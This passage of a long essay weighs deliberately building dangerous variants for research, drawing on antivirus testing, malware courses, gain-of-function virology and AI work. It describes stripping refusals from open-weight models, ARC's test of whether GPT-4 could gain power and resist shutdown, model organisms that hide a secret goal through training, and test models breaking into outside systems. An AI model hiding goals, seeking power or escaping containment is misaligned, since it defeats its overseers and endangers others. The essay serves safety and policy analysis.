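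By then, the argument for using existing specimens had become stronger because researchers were finding more than 45,000 unique samples a day in 2009, and testers could easily get fresh ones. But it had also become weaker, because many products now consulted the vendor's servers while they worked, so testers could no longer freeze them properly. The paper also considers a vendor that claims to block every program of a certain type, including types of attack criminals have not tried yet. Nobody can check that claim with specimens from the wild, because no specimens of untried attacks exist.

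New kinds of device raise the same difficulty. *Sample creation not considered harmful* (Medeiros Nunes de Castro and Aycock, 2013) argued that testing standards were biased towards existing malware and common platforms, and so gave little guidance on evaluating anything unusual.

Targeted attacks forced a bigger change. In these attacks, criminals or spies choose a victim and design their methods around that victim's defences. If the victim had bought a different security product, the attackers would have built a different attack, so replaying an old attack against several products proves little. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing Protection Against Targeted Attacks* (2016) therefore advise testers to design attacks for the particular network in the test, and possibly for the products on it. AMTSO compares this to penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system.

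In its 2016 guidelines, AMTSO still tries to keep the danger inside the laboratory. A tester might want to use a real, unreported software flaw, but keeping it secret for a test could leave ordinary users exposed. AMTSO suggests that testers instead build known flaws into their own copy of a common program. The attack is then new to the security product, but the flaw exists only on the test machines.

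Commercial laboratories now routinely stage their own attacks. In its *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2022* (2022), the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives used demonstration programs that tried to give an attacker a stable connection to the target computer. For its *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2024* (2024), it ran 15 different attacks by hand. Vendors could opt out before the test began, so the published results cover only those willing to take part.

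AV-TEST, a German laboratory, tested 21 products against ten staged attacks each. Five attacks tried to plant ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, and five tried to steal data. Selinger (2024) reports in *Disguise and deception* that the products prevented damage in 209 of the 210 runs. In the other, the product detected the ransomware but did not stop it from encrypting the computer. AV-TEST says it used very recent malware and copied real attackers' methods, so its testers may have invented less than the Consumer Reports contractor did. But they still assembled the attacks themselves, which Kaspersky's 2006 condition would hardly have allowed.

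The latest guidance covers products that protect AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to act on someone's behalf. AMTSO adopted it on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page, which now lists the 2009 paper in an archive with most of the older guidance. The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) accepts attacks created by testers alongside publicly known ones, as long as the tester documents each attack's origin and purpose. An attack normally counts only if it succeeds when the security product is switched off, a check that would have caught the non-working samples Harley worried about. Testers should use invented data, avoid unnecessary risk to public systems, and withhold details that would reveal a new method of attack. The industry now mostly asks whether an attack works, whether it can get out and what the tester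 publishes, rather than who wrote it.

### The Calgary course

The University of Calgary faced the same objections in 2003, three years before Consumer Reports, when it announced an undergraduate course in which students would write viruses and other malware. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) called the course badly misguided. John Aycock, who taught it, replied that professionals who want to stop viruses need to be able to write one. Cluley objected, as he would again in 2006, that there were already plenty of viruses, about 80,000 at the time. The university refused to drop the course, according to Times Higher Education's *PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'* (2003).

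Aycock and Barker, his head of department, described how they had tried to make the course safe in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (2004). They argue that technical barriers are not enough, because a student can work on a virus somewhere else. Students spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before entering the laboratory, and they had to sign a legal agreement. They worked in pairs, and a computer would not start a session until both partners had logged in, so misuse would have required collusion.

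The room had brick walls, one door and no network connection to the outside. The only cables leaving it carried pictures from two security cameras. Nobody, including Aycock, could take a phone or a disk past a line of bright tape on the floor. He and Barker had first planned to let students bring in disks if they left them there, but dropped the idea when reviewers criticised it. Every self-spreading program had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from working outside the laboratory's machines or after December 2003. When the course ended, staff wiped the drives.

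Aycock and Barker report only minor maintenance problems, none involving security, though one course is limited evidence. They acknowledge that they had not measured whether the lessons in law and ethics made anyone behave more safely, and that their plan for an escaped virus covered only the forensic investigation afterwards. They would have tried to warn antivirus companies, but could not be sure of reaching the right people in time. The university's next course of this kind, on spyware and spam, got a friendlier reaction. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* quotes the head of one security company saying that he would rather hire someone who already knew how such things worked.

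### Hidden Tear

In August 2015 Utku Sen, a Turkish security researcher, published the source code of working ransomware called Hidden Tear, and soon afterwards that of a second program, EDA2. He intended both for education. He limited what Hidden Tear could do and deliberately left weaknesses in it, which he expected would let victims recover their files if criminals used the code.

Criminals did use Sen's ransomware code. Security Intelligence, an IBM news site, counted 24 harmful variants by early 2016. It also reported an objection from Kaspersky's researchers that the security profession already had plenty of ransomware to learn from. Sen had planted weaknesses in the code as a precaution. According to Softpedia's *EDA2 Open Source Ransomware Code Used in Real-Life Attacks*, other researchers used one of them to help the victims of an early variant, but Security Affairs' *No more open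 source ransomware* cites an analysis by the security company Trend Micro that found those victims' files unrecoverable.

The precaution failed with a later variant, Magic. Sen had planned to use a back door in EDA2 to get the decryption keys from the criminals' server. Tripwire's *Hidden Tear Project* recounts that the server was on a free hosting service, which shut it down after a complaint, so he couldn't get the keys. The criminals offered to help the victims for free if Sen paid them three bitcoins and withdrew his code. He took both projects offline, but other people had already copied them. Antazo, Gelera and colleagues, in *New Open Source Ransomware Based on Hidden Tear and EDA2*, found three new strains within two weeks, some apparently aimed at businesses. Sen has since apologised.

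Calgary's students and Sen both wrote new malware for teaching. The students' programs stayed in a locked room until staff erased them, while Sen released his publicly and relied on safeguards inside the code. Anyone who has the code can remove such safeguards, and the author can't recall the copies.

### What carries over to AI models

A dangerous variant of a model is a file, like a virus, so the contrast between Calgary and Hidden Tear applies to it. Someone who publishes such a model "for research" is in Sen's position, and trained refusals offer no more protection than his back door did, as Palisade's work on Llama 3 showed. The argument over what counts as creating a virus also applies to models. Training the refusals out of a model resembles repackaging an old virus, because it adds no ability, whereas training in a harmful skill is creation by either side's definition. The comparison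 with repackaging is imperfect, since a model without refusals may be far more useful to a criminal than the original.

The argument that researchers should use existing specimens applies only partly to AI models. In 2006 antivirus testers could collect hundreds of new viruses a day that criminals had written, so anyone who wanted to write more had to explain why those were not enough. Researchers who want an open-weight model without refusals may also find that somebody has already made one, and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face provide examples of bad behaviour that nobody planted. But there may be no existing example of a particular hidden fault, or of what an attacker could do with an unreleased model.

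OpenAI faced the second problem with gpt-oss. The equivalent of a retrospective test would have been to release the model, wait for criminals to fine-tune it and measure what they had made. An antivirus vendor can respond to a bad result by sending customers an improved product, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss from people who had already downloaded it. To get results in time to affect the release, it had to fine-tune a dangerous version itself.

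## Enhanced pathogens and weapons research done for defence

Some virologists defend making a dangerous flu virus much as OpenAI defended altering gpt-oss. They argue that a bird flu virus might evolve to spread between people, and that if scientists produce such a virus first, in a secure laboratory, health officials may have time to prepare.

Virologists use the term gain-of-function for a broad range of experiments, many of them low-risk. The public dispute is about the small number that could produce a pathogen able to start a pandemic. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who advised the US government, estimates in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do such work. These experiments are a closer precedent for training a model in a harmful skill than car-crash tests or antivirus tests are, because the researchers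 may create a new hazard that could spread far beyond the laboratory.

### The bird flu experiments of 2011

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, wanted to know whether it could also become able to spread between mammals, which would make a human pandemic more plausible. In 2011, Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, scientists announced that they had made a virus in the laboratory that could spread this way.

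The US government's biosecurity advisers, Imperiale among them, first recommended publishing the two papers with some details removed. In early 2012 officials called the advisers to a meeting in Maryland, where they had to choose between full publication and none. A foreign government considered one of the drafts too dangerous to send by post or email. Francis Collins, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, argued for publication. So did Anthony Fauci, whose office at NIH had paid for the experiments. The advisers voted to publish both papers. Imperiale found the public health argument compelling, but he remembers wondering at the airport afterwards what would happen if something went wrong.

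Critics feared that terrorists could follow the papers as instructions, or that a laboratory worker might catch an altered virus and pass it on. Removing details from a paper helps only with the first danger. The altered viruses had existed for months by the time the advisers met, so they could only decide who could read about them. Simon Wain-Hobson writes in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began. He is a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns against such research.

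H5N1 researchers agreed to pause their work while others debated it, and resumed in early 2013. During the pause, the government issued rules for federally funded "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that could do harm if misapplied.

### Whether the experiments helped

Fauci defended the experiments by arguing that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature than in a laboratory, and that the need to stay ahead of it justified work that might look risky. But even if most of the danger comes from nature, a risky experiment is worthwhile only if its results reduce the natural danger by more than the experiment adds. Supporters expected the results to help with surveillance and vaccines.

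Supporters hoped the research would improve surveillance, because officials who knew which changes allowed the virus to spread could look for them in nature. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, doubted that laboratory findings were reliable enough for this. He pointed to a drug-resistant flu virus that had spread around the world a few years earlier. Virologists had already put its key mutation into a common flu strain and found that it severely weakened the virus. But as that strain evolved outside the laboratory, the mutation became an advantage, so anyone relying on the laboratory result would have wrongly dismissed it. Lipsitch concluded that a finding about one strain may not hold for another, and may be out of date before it is published.

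His example shows only that such findings can mislead. A health agency might still want a list of suspicious mutations, provided it did not treat every unlisted mutation as safe.

Kawaoka claimed a more definite benefit for vaccines, telling critics that the work had already shown that countries should maintain stockpiles of bird flu vaccine. This seems reasonable, because a government deciding whether to keep a stockpile mainly needs to know that the virus could come to spread between mammals, which the experiments showed. But the government doesn't need to know exactly how, so even if Kawaoka is right, his argument supports announcing the general result better than it supports publishing the method. He was also defending his own work, and his claim doesn't establish how many governments changed their plans because of the experiments.

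Wain-Hobson goes further and says that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. He notes that the next pandemic after the bird flu experiments came from a coronavirus, and that H5N1 has not caused one. This counts against the broad promise of staying ahead of nature. But it's weaker evidence against preparing for H5N1, since preparing for a threat can be sensible even if it does not arrive.

In 2014 Lipsitch and a colleague used records of laboratory infections to argue that each study carried a small but real risk of starting a chain of transmission. They also described safer ways to get the same information. Some prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the infection data, and Kawaoka denied that the alternatives were good enough. Antivirus testers had the same argument about retrospective tests, but they could run both methods and compare the results. Virologists cannot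 easily do that, because they would have to run the dangerous experiment that the critics want to avoid.

Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, saw the uncertain benefits as a reason to continue, because research often produces useful results that nobody expected. He is right about research in general, but his argument applies equally to every experiment, so it cannot justify choosing an especially dangerous one.

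The experiments answered a real question about whether the virus could change in this way. There is much less evidence that the detailed results improved surveillance or vaccines, and the people who say they did include the scientist who did the experiments and the official who funded them.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

A series of accidents in 2014 did more to change US policy than the argument about benefits had. In June, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax. On 1 July, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room at NIH. Soon afterwards, news broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. These incidents made it harder to argue that the best American laboratories did not make such mistakes.

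That month Lipsitch and about twenty others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium on gain-of-function experiments, but the group settled on asking for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits, and hundreds of scientists signed its statement. Racaniello and others published a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards, which also received hundreds of signatures.

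A few months later the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza viruses and certain coronaviruses, so that it could assess the research and write a permanent policy. The pause applied according to the family of virus and the type of experiment, and it stopped a good deal of harmless work. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to pause all his laboratory studies of seasonal flu, although he says he was not proposing to create a new virus. Another virologist lost several months of work on a strain he describes as low-risk.

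The government lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced case-by-case review. Any proposal that might create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen needed approval from an anonymous committee in the Department of Health and Human Services. NIH decided which proposals to send to the committee.

A scientist who went through this process described it to Undark anonymously. The scientist's team had compared a weakened version of the virus that causes Covid-19 with one that also carried mutations found in nature. The second version replicated better and made animals sicker, though neither replicated as well as the original virus. In February 2022 the team asked NIH for money to find out why. An expert panel considered the proposal worth funding, but NIH insisted on the special review. The team argued unsuccessfully that its weakened virus could not compete with the strains already circulating.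 The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The department told Undark that it weighs potential health benefits against safety and security risks in its reviews.

Imperiale looked at a description of the proposal and said he would need more information to judge whether the experiment was too dangerous, but he was sure the review had taken too long. A delay of 29 months seems hard to defend either way. If the experiment was too dangerous, the team deserved to be told in 2022, and if it was acceptable, the delay destroyed much of the experiment's value.

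The pandemic turned a dispute among specialists into a political one. Many experts accept that Covid-19 might have started with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, though they disagree about whether the laboratory's experiments counted as gain-of-function research.

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more federally funded studies would need special review than before, but fewer than under a 2023 proposal. Review depended partly on lists of dangerous pathogens and partly on whether an experiment could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that research on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity, but regretted that the public would not get details of the risky projects.

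The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), requiring his officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The suspension applied to research that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Heads of agencies could make exceptions, but had to report them to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

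The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts found its wording so vague that it might stop valuable and fairly safe studies. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed some of the measures against misuse but warned that the order endangered research that protects people from disease.

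The replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), came in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It keeps the seven outcomes, but the one about making a host population more susceptible now covers animals and plants as well as people. The policy also covers research with a "substantial risk" of producing one of these outcomes, so scientists can break the rule without intending to make anything dangerous.

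A wider category below the ban is called potential dangerous gain-of-function research. It covers experiments that experts think have a non-trivial chance of producing one of the outcomes, but excludes those where they consider this possible but highly unlikely. The lead scientist must declare in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it may, an institutional panel of at least five people without conflicts of interest analyses the risks and benefits with the scientist. A single independent body that serves all federal agencies then reviews the full assessment, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency considering the grant.

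Scientists must also keep checking after the work starts. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they and their institutions can lose federal grants for up to five years. Because the system depends on scientists judging their own proposals, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" declarations each year.

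Wain-Hobson welcomed the ban and concluded, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), that it covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, objected that the forbidden categories were too broad and would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

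Even Lipsitch was unsure how agencies would apply the policy. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that they could be too permissive or too restrictive. Part of the difficulty is a footnote to the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The government says that the benefits of such research clearly do not outweigh the risks, but the footnote says that officials should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. An official who relies on the footnote could approve a project that another official would consider forbidden.

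NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, says that potentially dangerous projects will stay paused until the agency has set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still described them as paused in November 2026, around the time the guidance was due.

### Where defence fits in

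A government that wants to protect its population from a biological weapon can make much the same argument as the flu researchers, except that it is trying to anticipate an enemy instead of nature. Other countries have some historical reason to distrust that argument. Zimmer and Mueller note that both the United States and Russia studied wheat-killing fungi and other crop diseases for their biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. Knowing how to spread a crop disease can help an attacker, but a defender may want the same knowledge to estimate how bad an attack would be, so outsiders who see only the experiment may be unable to tell which purpose it serves.

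The 2026 policy allows for defensive work in two ways. It does not prohibit developing medicines, vaccines and other countermeasures against bioterrorism and biological weapons. Senior officials can also request a faster review, within 30 days, for research that is critical to national security or responds directly to a declared emergency, if they believe that the benefits exceed the risks. The policy states no exception for forbidden experiments that have a defensive purpose.

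A difficult case arises when government scientists have a vaccine and want to know whether an enemy could alter the pathogen to evade it. They could find out by making the altered pathogen themselves, but making a pathogen that defeats a vaccine is one of the seven outcomes. They can get federal money to develop the vaccine, but probably not to make the strain that would test it, unless officials apply the footnote about countermeasures.

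A good reason to keep that limit is that a defender who builds a threat no enemy has built creates another place from which it could leak or be stolen. The defender may also prompt a rival to start similar work, particularly if the rival doesn't believe the stated purpose. The case for building is stronger when there is specific evidence that an enemy already has the weapon, because the defender then adds less to the danger. Under the new policy, intelligence and defence agencies can share what they know with the independent review body, which could help it distinguish a known threat from an imagined one.

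Secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to check the decision. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations but leave out anything that could compromise national security. The public may therefore learn least about the projects with the strongest claim to be necessary.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Shevlane and colleagues sensibly limited their comparison with gain-of-function research to novel AI work that produces a dangerous skill. Removing the refusals from a model that already has such a skill adds much less to its abilities than the bird flu teams added to those of H5N1.

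The comparison works well for accidents. The CDC and NIH had trained staff and strict rules, and still lost track of dangerous material three times in one summer. OpenAI also believed its test models were isolated before they broke into Hugging Face. In both fields, it would be unwise to approve a dangerous experiment on the assumption that containment never fails.

An escaped virus can spread from person to person without anyone's help. A stolen model normally spreads only if someone copies it, and it needs computers to run on, which are expensive for a large model. This limits how fast the harm could grow, though less so if the model can break into other machines. However, nobody can recall a published model, whereas an outbreak can end and people can acquire immunity.

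The argument about publishing the bird flu papers also applies to dangerous models, but a reader of those papers would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill to repeat the work. Someone who downloads a dangerous model's parameters gets the finished product, so publishing them is closer to distributing the virus than to publishing the paper. Kawaoka's argument about vaccine stockpiles is a reason to think that a paper reporting only the general result can still be useful. OpenAI took this approach when it published its findings about the altered gpt-oss without releasing the model.

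The case for a benefit can be stronger in AI than it was in virology. Fouchier and Kawaoka made viruses resembling ones that might evolve naturally, but nobody could be sure that evolution would take the same route. OpenAI started from the same parameters that attackers would have used, so its result applied directly to the release decision. Model organisms are more like the bird flu experiments because their faults are planted, and Lipsitch's flu mutation shows that a change can behave differently outside the laboratory.

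The biological rules would be hard to copy for AI because dangerous models are hard to define. For years, regulators in biology could start from lists of dangerous pathogens. There is no agreed list of dangerous AI models, and one would quickly go out of date. The lists caused problems in biology too. In 2017, safety officers at the University of Pittsburgh had police confiscate flu viruses from the virologist Seema Lakdawala because they believed the viruses were on a restricted list. She had ordered a weakened form for safety, and says the university eventually acknowledged that the samples were not dangerous. The university maintains that it followed the proper procedures.

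The 2026 policy moves away from lists and classifies experiments by what they might produce, an approach AI developers could adopt more easily. They could name the skills that matter and stop to review any training run likely to produce them. But a rule based on results would cover much more than deliberate attempts to build something dangerous. If a "substantial risk" of improving a harmful skill were enough to forbid a project, the rule would probably stop a lot of ordinary AI development, including training models to write better code. The biological definition partly avoids this problem by also requiring that the results could seriously harm society, and an AI rule would need a similar threshold.

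It would also need people who can predict what an experiment will do. The biological policy relies on experts to judge whether there is a non-trivial chance of a dangerous outcome. Virologists often disagree about that, and AI developers may find it even harder to judge, because they can find out how capable a model is only by training and testing it.

Biologists also have a common scale for containment, which AI developers lack. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions at each level, and the level determines which accidents they must report. According to NIH's summary of its rules (2026), laboratories at level two must immediately report an overt exposure to a pathogen, while those at levels three and four must also report a potential one. A draft revision would require laboratories at the top two levels to report every incident. These rules work because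 "level three" means much the same thing in different laboratories. In AI, a "sandbox" could be a computer with no outside connection or a program with a few blocked addresses, so a regulator can learn little from the word alone about how a company has contained a model.

The greatest difference may be funding. The US government has controlled gain-of-function research mainly by choosing what to fund, and it acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all of it. It only "strongly encourages" laboratories with no federal funding to set up similar reviews, although it warns that those that do not may find it harder to get grants later. That warning matters to a university that might want a grant, but very little to the leading AI companies, which pay for their own training runs.

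The biological rules also do not cover AI models that work on biology. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The exemption includes using software to design new forms of biological agents, and the ban applies only when somebody proposes to make them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a new oversight body that will review the use of AI in biology, but under the policy this group only monitors developments and cannot stop a project. A company could therefore train a model to be as capable as possible in virology without anyone's approval under the policy.

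## Deciding whether the dangerous variant is needed

A company in that position has to decide for itself whether it needs the dangerous model. People who build such models usually argue that not knowing what a model can do is riskier than testing it carefully. Whether they are right in a given case depends on how much the test would reveal, how likely an accident is and what a safer test would find.

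### ARC's test of GPT-4

The argument came up in 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. Before the release, a project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, had tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. The project, which later became a separate organisation called METR, described the work at the time as early-stage and said it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

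ARC told the model that it was running on a cloud server and set it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. It also gave the model ways to run code, browse the web and pass tasks to fresh copies of itself. A researcher carried out each step for the model and could refuse. GPT-4 fell short of the evaluators' threshold. One of them explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an Asterisk interview about the project, that the threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted.

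Some people who read about the test thought it was reckless, and said that nobody would release a new virus to see whether it spread. The reply from within ARC was that the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the release OpenAI was already planning. At that stage the larger danger was that developers would underestimate a model and get into trouble as a result, and careful testers could make the risk of an accident very small by comparison.

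This is a good defence of the GPT-4 test but a weaker one of dangerous variants. ARC tested a model that the public was about to get, so an accident could hardly have done more damage than the release. The reply also acknowledged that the risks of testing would matter more with more intelligent models, and if ARC began to fine-tune them. A dangerous variant can do harm that the released version could not, so its makers can't argue that an accident would do little more damage than the release.

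Few people would disagree with Shevlane and colleagues that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities. The claim that underestimating the model is the larger of the two risks is more open to dispute, but a developer can test it by making a rough numerical estimate of each risk.

### A break-even test

The first number depends on what the developer compares the variant with. Almost any test looks valuable compared with no test at all. The philosopher Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, uses an invented example to show why comparing an experiment only with doing nothing is a mistake. One experiment has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01 per cent chance of starting a pandemic that kills a billion. On average, it saves a net 8.9 million lives. A second experiment has the same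 probabilities, but it would save 9.9 million people if it worked and kill 10 million if it went wrong. On average, it saves about 9,000 more lives, so a funder should prefer it, even though the first experiment's benefits far exceed its risks.

Lipsitch and his co-authors take the same view of bird flu experiments. As Selgelid (2016) explains in *Gain-of-Function Research*, they want each study judged on its marginal benefit, meaning what it adds to the results of safer research.

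For an AI developer that plans to release a model, this comparison gives a simple rule. The variant is worth building only if the harm it prevents, beyond what the best safer test would prevent, is greater than the accident risk it adds. In symbols, with everything measured against that safer test:

extra chance of an accident < chance that the model is too dangerous to release × gain in the chance of finding out × (harm of a bad release ÷ harm of an accident)

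Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is too dangerous to release. If it is, the best safer test would reveal this 50 per cent of the time, and a dangerous variant would reveal it 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a bad release and an accident with the variant would do equal harm. Using the variant instead of the safer test would then prevent a bad release in 1.5 per cent of cases (5 per cent × the 30-point difference in detection). If building and testing the variant adds more than a 1.5 per cent chance of an accident, the developer should use the safer test.

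The table shows how the limit moves when one assumption changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Model too dangerous | Found without variant | Found with variant | Harm of an accident, against a bad release | Highest acceptable accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 50% | 80% | Equal | 1.5% |
| Compared with no test at all | 5% | 0% | 80% | Equal | 4% |
| Better safe test | 5% | 75% | 80% | Equal | 0.25% |
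| Milder accident | 5% | 50% | 80% | One tenth | 15% |
| Worse accident | 5% | 50% | 80% | Ten times | 0.15% |

Comparing the variant with running no test at all nearly triples the risk that seems acceptable, which is the error Evans warns about. The severity of the accident, which the last two rows vary, matters even more. A stripped copy of a public open-weight model might belong in the row for a milder accident, while a company's strongest unreleased model, trained to attack computer networks, might belong in the row for a worse one.

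Nobody knows these numbers accurately, but *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) gives some idea of how much the quality of testing can matter. It models testers trying to detect when AI systems cross a threshold of danger, using tests that become much less sensitive above a certain level. In two scenarios with different detection rates, the chance of missing the crossing was about 10 per cent in one and 40 per cent in the other. Assuming a gain of 30 percentage points is therefore not absurd, though the figure comes from a mathematical model and not from real tests.

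The rule also assumes that the developer would act on a bad result. If there is only an even chance that managers would hold the model back, the limit in the starting example falls to 0.75 per cent. If they have already decided to release it regardless, the limit is zero. The rule does not account for false alarms either. A variant can show harm that no real attacker could cause, and so keep a useful model from the public.

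Weighing the benefit against the risk is even harder for research on planted faults, because the benefit is knowledge that might help with many later models. But the researchers can at least name a decision that their result would change, such as whether a company should use a particular method of detecting deception. If they can't, they are relying on Racaniello's argument about unexpected discoveries.

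### How small risks add up

Developers usually run a variant more than once, and the total risk of an accident grows with each run. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per run, the total over 15 runs is just under the 1.5 per cent limit. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To stay within the limit over 1,000 runs, the developer would need to keep the risk below about one in 66,000 per run.

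Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made the same calculation for virology. They used an estimate, which they considered conservative, of about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in US laboratories at biosafety level three. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20 per cent chance of at least one infection. They cite an estimate that an infected worker would have at least a 10 per cent chance of starting a widespread flu outbreak, which makes the whole programme's risk of starting one roughly 2 per cent. No single laboratory would notice a risk of that size in its own records, so someone has to add up the risk across the programme.

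AI companies have begun to collect comparable figures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models getting into the systems of three organisations during tests. Willison (2026) quotes the company's count of six such runs, four of them affecting the same organisation, among the 141,006 it reviewed. That is about one run in 23,500, but the cluster of four suggests that the runs were not independent. When many runs share a faulty test environment, multiplying the per-run risk by the number of runs overstates the chance of at least one accident and understates the chance of several. A developer can then remove much of the risk by finding the shared fault before the first run.

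### Safer substitutes

Flu researchers had many alternatives to making a more contagious virus. Lipsitch and Galvani listed experiments on single viral proteins, on viruses that cannot reproduce and on seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity. They thought several of these would be more informative, because researchers could cheaply compare many natural viruses instead of studying a few artificial ones. They conceded that a full understanding of how flu spreads would eventually require work with whole viruses.

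Whether a safer substitute is good enough depends on the goal. Evans cites an analysis by the firm Gryphon Scientific that found gain-of-function research uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research. Safer methods could therefore serve most of the goals, but an absolute ban would give up the unique benefits of gain-of-function research for the rest.

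Evans also found a loophole in the 2017 US rules, which allowed a dangerous experiment if no equally effective and less risky method could answer "the same question". Scientists who change their method usually change their question a little, so hardly any alternative would qualify. AI developers could use the same loophole. The only way to learn how well a particular model does at virology after a particular course of training is to train it that way and test it. But there are several ways to find out whether an amateur could use the model to make a weapon, and even more ways to decide whether to release it. The developer should therefore write down the decision it has to make, then look for the safest evidence that would settle it.

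One substitute is a smaller model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes using simplified models to check whether safety methods work. If a method of detecting hidden behaviour fails on a small model, there is little reason to trust it on a large one. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on models of increasing size and extend the trend. Extrapolation is less reliable for estimating how dangerous the largest model could become, because a skill may improve suddenly with size. The engineers at BORAX-I had the same problem when they extrapolated from smaller power surges.

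Researchers can also use a harmless task in place of a harmful one. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, suggested giving a model the secret goal of telling users that it hates them, so the worst it could do would be to insult someone. The researchers would label some requests as training and others as real use, and let the model write private notes before each answer. During training they would reward only helpful, harmless and honest answers. Afterwards they would switch the label to real use to see whether the model went back to its secret goal. If it did, they would have shown that a model can hide a goal throughout its training.

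A stand-in can mislead, as the antivirus testers found with Spycar. Ordinary safety training might remove an insult more or less easily than a subtle form of sabotage. Stand-ins for skills have a similar weakness. A developer could fine-tune its model in an obscure but harmless branch of chemistry to measure how much specialised training adds, but the gain might be quite different in a dangerous branch.

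Simulation lets researchers test a model on the real task without harming anyone. When ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could carry on after stealing someone's identity, it told the model that the theft had succeeded and observed what it did next. Researchers can test a long criminal plan this way without completing any of the crimes. But simulation doesn't make the model any less capable, so it does little to reduce the risk of escape, and the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

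The last substitute is to study faults that nobody planted. Hubinger and colleagues rank the evidence from model organisms by how much the researchers did to produce the misbehaviour. The weakest evidence is a model that misbehaves because researchers trained or instructed it to, which shows only that such behaviour is possible. A fault that appears in a training set-up chosen to encourage it is somewhat better evidence, and one that appears in normal training is better still. The most worrying would be a fault that appeared even though the developers had designed the training to prevent it. A natural fault is therefore better evidence of how likely a problem is than one that researchers forced on a model.

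Natural faults are less useful for checking a detection method, because researchers need to know the right answer in advance. If a method finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the model may have no fault or the method may have missed it. When researchers plant the fault themselves, they know there is something to find.

That is one of the two cases in which a dangerous variant seems hard to replace, and in that case the variant can nearly always be small and its fault trivial. The other case is when attackers will soon have exactly the same parameters, as they did with gpt-oss. A smaller model or a harmless task would then give only a rough idea of what they might achieve.

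### Were the models too weak to do harm?

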